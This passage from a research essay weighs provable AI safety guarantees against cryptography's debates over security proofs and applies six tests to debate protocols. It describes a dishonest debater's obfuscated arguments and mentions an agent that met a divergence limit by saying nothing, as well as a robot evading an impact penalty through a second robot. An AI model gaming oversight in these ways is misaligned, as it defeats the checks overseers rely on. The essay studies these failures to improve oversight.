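| Impact penalties | The agent learns to optimise the penalised reward | The penalty captures the damage people mind | By trial, in small worlds | Random goals worked surprisingly well in simulations |
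| Provable corrigibility | The assistant asks first, tells the truth and leaves the switch working | Its learned scores are nearly right on every history | Sampling can refute it but not confirm it | Almost certainly false of today's scores |
| Trusted demonstrator | A quantilizer does at most 1/q times the demonstrator's harm | The demonstrator rarely does harm | Yes, from a long record | Plausible for routine work, not for unprecedented feats |
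| Guaranteed safe AI | The system meets its specification in the world model | The model omits nothing that matters | In closed, engineered settings | Good for brakes, poor for people |
| Verified networks and software | The program meets its specification | The computer, the tools and the surrounding code behave as modelled | Mostly | Testers found their bugs here, not in what the proofs covered |
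| Impossibility theorems | No method can verify every system | One method must handle every program | Yes, by looking at how the builders work | False of systems built for verification |

Some of these premises restate the goal, such as Nayebi's requirement that a truthfulness score never err. The quantilizer's premise replaces the goal with an easier question, much as a hospital can count a surgeon's disasters without defining good surgery. The premises behind verified software hold in a narrow domain, where engineers can say exactly what a program should do. Impact penalties are harder to classify. In simulations, preserving an agent's ability to pursue random goals often protected the right things, although it is not the same as preserving what people value.

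The premises that people can check are mostly about machines and records. The others are mostly about what people want, or how a learned component behaves in situations that are new to it. More work may make more of these premises checkable, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that observing people, however extensively, will not make all of them checkable.

### How cryptographers judge an assumption

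Cryptographers have argued about premises like these for decades. Very few practical encryption systems have an unconditional proof of security. Instead, the designer proves that anyone who could break the system could also solve a problem believed to be hard, such as finding the two large primes that multiply to a given number. Naor (2003) points out in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* that such a proof shows only that either the system is secure or the assumption is false.

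Naor imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who tells her colleague Bob about a new scheme for signing electronic documents. Bob asks what it assumes. Alice replies, in effect, that it assumes nobody can forge a new signature after seeing many genuine ones. She has moved the problem into her assumption, and Bob is bothered that this may be no weaker than assuming the scheme is secure.

Naor suggests asking how somebody could show that an assumption is false. For factoring, a designer can publish the product of two large primes as a challenge. If somebody sends back the primes, the designer can check them with one multiplication. Naor sorts assumptions by how much work it takes to set such a challenge and check a solution. The premises in the last column fit his classes only loosely, but the comparison is useful.

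| How somebody could refute the assumption | Example from cryptography | Similar premise in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a short published puzzle whose answer is quick to check | Factoring is hard | A lie detector never errs |
| Solve a puzzle that gets much longer as the assumed chance of failure shrinks | Nobody can undo RSA encryption without the key | A demonstrator causes a disaster at most once in a million actions |
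| Supply an attacking program, which the designer then has to run | Nobody can forge a signature after choosing which examples to see | A learned score stays accurate when an agent trains against it |
| No known way | Any program that produces a certain pair of numbers must "know" a secret | A person wants what the robot has inferred, and not the opposite |

The first two rows require very different amounts of work. For an assumption that attackers succeed less than once in a trillion attempts, the work in the first row grows with the number of digits in a trillion, while the work in the second grows with a trillion itself.

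An assumption that is easy to refute may still be false. For example, the claim that a lie detector never errs belongs in the first row because one misjudged sentence would refute it, and such a sentence almost certainly exists. Naor also acknowledges that his classes don't account for how long people have tried to break an assumption, which is a major reason to trust one. Most premises in AI safety have hardly any history of failed attacks, whereas factoring has a long one.

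Naor wanted designers to treat a system's users the same way, by making falsifiable assumptions about what people can do and proving security from those assumptions. The Minecraft study did something like this when it tested its models of a human builder against recordings.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes argued in *Another look at "provable security"* (2007) that theorems and proofs often have limited relevance to the security of real systems. *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography* (2010), also by Koblitz and Menezes, describes newcomers who expect security proofs to rest on a few well-studied problems and instead find "a menagerie of ornate and bizarre mathematical problems".

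Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai, both leading theorists, made a similar complaint in 2016. They feared that cryptography might end up with proofs in which "the underlying assumption is that the scheme itself is secure". They wanted assumptions that make sense independently of the scheme that uses them.

An assumption made for a single scheme also attracts few critics. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), Koblitz and Menezes explain that a researcher who refutes such an assumption may have broken only the proof, not the scheme. The scheme's promoters can then publish a new proof from a slightly different assumption, and the researcher's work no longer matters to anybody. Safety theorems have the same problem when each depends on its own conditions about scores invented for that theorem.

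Their best example of a proof that didn't match the real system is about Bluetooth. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point with two coordinates, x and y, and combines the point it receives with a secret number to get a shared key. Both devices then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. Yehuda Lindell published a security proof for this procedure in 2009. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. An attacker between the devices changes both y coordinates to 0. In a quarter of cases, both devices get the key 0, which the attacker knows. The displayed numbers still match, because the devices calculate them from the x coordinates alone. In Lindell's proof, the numbers depended on both coordinates, so the owner would almost certainly have seen a mismatch.

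Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, answered the original critique, which had already appeared online. He argued against simply assuming that a system is secure, because people can judge a simple assumption much better than a complicated one. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A theorem shows that hard problems have such proofs if some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse. Most people find that assumption believable, so the theorem made plausible a claim that intuition suggests is false.

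Goldreich also argued that rigour matters most when there is an adversary, because the adversary acts after the designer has finished and looks for whatever the designer failed to expect. He therefore thought a designer may make assumptions about an adversary's computing power but not about its strategy. He blamed many failures on definitions. Some texts defined encryption as secure if nobody could work out the key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets this definition, just as an empty list meets a careless specification for sorting.

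The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs rule out whole classes of attack, letting testers concentrate on the assumptions, and say they oppose misleading hype, not proofs. Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, likewise concludes that the method is sound if designers choose their assumptions carefully. Goldreich makes the better case on whether to do the mathematics, and Koblitz and Menezes on what to tell the public. The evidence from verified software supports both, since testers found the bugs in the assumptions and knew to look there because of the proofs.

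### From a model to a real system

Lindell's theorem was about a mathematical model of Bluetooth, but the attack was on real devices. Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot, whom Koblitz and Menezes quote, warn against assuming that a real system has every property proved of its mathematical model. It is useful to ask how much of what holds in the model also holds in the real system.

Koen Holtman, who has published several correctness proofs for corrigible agents, treats this as separate from the proof. He considers the technical problem of corrigibility mostly solved, but accepts that until somebody builds artificial general intelligence, people can only speculate about how hard it would be to make it corrigible. He also notes that complete certainty is impossible, because fallible people have to build the system, train it and write the proof.

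Engineers in fields such as nuclear power handle this step with a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer divides the main claim into smaller claims until each has evidence behind it, and reviewers look for reasons the evidence might not support the claim. A theorem can support one branch of such an argument, but its premises then become claims that need their own evidence, such as test results for the brakes or a surgeon's record.

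*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda drawn up after a conference of more than 100 participants, uses the systems engineering terms verification and validation. Verification checks whether the builders followed the specification, and validation checks whether they built the right system. The program that always returns an empty list passes verification but fails validation.

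### Six tests

Together, the cases and the cryptographers' experience suggest six questions to ask about any safety guarantee.

*Is the premise easier to establish than the conclusion?* A locked fence passes this test because an inspector can look at it. An approved list of DNA sequences also passes. The toy theorem's assumption of a perfect judge fails. A premise can pass and still be hard to establish, as Russell's square-root example showed.

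*Could evidence refute the premise before anybody deploys the system?* The monitor on a driverless car assumes a braking distance, and an afternoon of braking tests on a wet track could show that the assumption is wrong. An inferred goal can't be checked this way if behaviour is the only evidence, because the opposite goal can fit that behaviour equally well. LawZero's theorem about dangerous predictors is an intermediate case, because its two quantities have definite values but nobody yet knows how to measure them.

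*Can all the premises hold at once in a realistic system?* Premises that each look harmless can still conflict. Koblitz and Menezes describe a signature scheme called XMSS-T, whose proof used a function with random-looking outputs and assumed that no output came from exactly one input. But in a random function with equally many inputs and outputs, about 37 per cent of outputs come from exactly one input, so a function that met the second condition would not look random. Nayebi's theorem for many rounds has a similar problem. Its conditions on the weights can hold together only for discount factors below 1/11, but designers often choose 0.99. The car with a monitor and a backup passes this test on a dry road, because it can have both good brakes and good sensors.

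*Does the bound stay useful with realistic numbers?* If a demonstrator causes one disaster in a million actions, the bound for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is one in 100,000, which a developer can use. The bound on how often Plaut and colleagues' agent asks questions is not useful in ten dimensions, where it takes about 10⁴⁴ steps to fall to 1 per cent. Cryptography has more extreme cases. Designers of some lattice-based encryption cite a theorem that any method for breaking the average case of one problem can be used to solve the hardest case of another. With one reasonable choice of parameters, solving the second problem could take 2⁵⁰⁴ times as long as breaking the first. An attack that took one second would then show only that the second problem can be solved in about 10¹⁵² seconds, which is consistent with the problem being as hard as anyone believes.

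A system with a useless bound may still be safe, since a better proof may exist, but it may also be unsafe. The proof for the signature scheme MQDSS guaranteed nothing about any particular key size, and the scheme's designers chose sizes meant to force an attacker to perform 2¹²⁸ operations. Attackers then found a method that needed 2⁹⁵, about eight billion times fewer, without contradicting the theorem.

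*Does the guarantee weaken gradually when a premise is slightly false?* If a demonstrator causes disasters twice as often as her record suggests, the quantilizer's limit only doubles. But an arbitrarily small mistake about a person's discount factor can lead a robot to infer a goal almost unrelated to hers. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also does badly on this test, because its theorem no longer covers an event after the mentor has caused it a single time.

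*Does the guarantee survive an agent that optimises against it?* This is Goldreich's point about adversaries. The approved list of sequences passes, because the argument assumes nothing about the AI system's goals or intelligence. The limit on how far an agent may diverge from an imitator fails, because the agent in the Mixtral experiment learned to stay within the limit by saying nothing. A penalty on one robot's impact also fails if the robot can build a second robot without the penalty.

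These tests are for people deciding whether to rely on a guarantee, and a result that fails one of them may still be good research. The off-switch game explains why uncertainty can give a machine a reason to defer, which is useful to understand even if nobody can supply the right prior.

### AI debate and its changing premise

AI debate, which was not one of the eight cases, shows what can happen when researchers take a doubtful premise seriously. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a person with limited time judges which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose work is too complicated for people to check.

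Suppose one AI system writes a long program, and a second system objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first cites the documentation of a library that the function uses, and the second replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one installed. A person can then settle the argument by checking which version is installed, without reading the program.

The theorem in the 2018 proposal shows that if both debaters play as well as possible, a judge with limited time can reach the right answer to any question a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomical amount of time. But the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. No real system does, so this version fails the test of whether its premises can hold in a realistic system.

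Beth Barnes described in 2020 how much this matters. Suppose a very long number is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but not which one. If he guesses, the dishonest debater divides the chosen range into ten again. After twelve rounds, the chance that he has guessed right every time is one in a trillion. With unlimited computing power, the honest debater would have found the factor. Debates like this, known as obfuscated arguments, had also arisen in experiments.

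#### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the honest debater's need for unlimited computing power. In their protocols, the honest debater can win with not much more computation than the problem itself requires, even if the opponent has unlimited computation. In the simplest version, if solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T, which for a million steps is about 20 million, ignoring constants. The person still answers only a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is.

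In exchange, they need a different premise, which they call a key requirement and limitation. The debaters must be able to write out a complete chain of reasoning that people could verify with enough time and care. The opponent then only has to point to a wrong step. This premise is much easier to check than unlimited computing power, since a developer can see whether a system produces such arguments. But it excludes conclusions that a system reaches by hunches it can't put into words, and writing everything down can take a lot of work.

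(The protocols use two debaters because the classic theorems about checking a single powerful machine fail when the check relies on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends some single-machine methods to problems of this kind.)

#### Assigning probabilities to subclaims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, wanted to keep debates short without bringing back obfuscated arguments. One debater, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, so he doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must pick a subclaim whose probability he has got wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach a question a person can answer. Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob's probabilities are.

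If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will usually pick a true subclaim, where his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same thing again, his estimate is off by about 0.01. She therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she cannot find.

Under the stability premise, an honest Alice needs arguments that don't depend too heavily on any one subclaim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. In a mathematical proof that depends on ten steps, one wrong step is enough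 to invalidate the proof, so ρ is 10. Since a conclusion can change only if some subclaim does, ρ never has to exceed the number of subclaims.

The theorem has two halves. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable argument, her expected reward after d levels of subclaims is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

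(the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where a smaller η requires a larger Bob. The difference between honesty and dishonesty is therefore at most about 1/ρ^(d+1), which shrinks quickly:

| | 3 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 2 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/2,048 |
| ρ = 4 | 1/256 | 1/4,096 | 1/4,194,304 |
| ρ = 10 | 1/10,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/100,000,000,000 |

The stability premise does well on several of the tests. If it is false, Alice may lose with a true argument, but this doesn't help her win with a false one, so the debate becomes less useful but no less safe. Developers can also detect the failure, because Alice's average reward in training falls below a known threshold. Since the limit on her reward holds for every strategy available to her, it doesn't depend on guessing how she will try to cheat.

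The theorem does less well with realistic numbers. The size of Bob it requires grows like q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims at each level and n is the length of the question. In a modest debate with four subclaims, five levels, ρ = 2 and η equal to a tenth of the difference in reward, Bob may have to consult Alice's strategy about 170 billion × n times, ignoring constants. A much smaller Bob might be enough, but nobody has proved it.

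The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out. They have to assume that ordinary training will find a Bob who is as good. The limit on a dishonest Alice holds on average over a given distribution of questions, so coverage matters here too. All three versions of debate also rely on the person's answers at the end, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors as a problem for future protocols. They also say that a 2025 sketch of a full safety case for debate, by Irving and three other researchers, still has many gaps.

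Stating the stability premise also exposed it to criticism. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the others. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each subclaim by itself.

### Should early theory have to pass?

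A theorist could object that these tests would have ended work on debate in 2018. The first theorem about debate assumed unlimited computing power, as much good theory does, and two better theorems followed within seven years. Goldreich defends such simplifications as indispensable for exploring new ground, because they leave out details that would hide the main idea. He also points out that research does not advance in a straight line.

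The objection is right about what researchers should work on. Unrealistic premises are not a good reason to reject a first theorem. But the objection doesn't justify calling a system "provably safe" based on such a theorem, and people outside the field can't be expected to know that the phrase is conditional.

Some of the tests are also fair to apply from the start because they need only pen and paper. A theorist can check whether a premise merely restates the conclusion, whether the premises contradict one another, and what the bound works out to with ordinary numbers. Goldreich himself regrets that theorists often neglect the last. Testing whether a premise is true of a real system, and whether it stays true under pressure from a capable agent, can wait until somebody proposes to rely on the guarantee.
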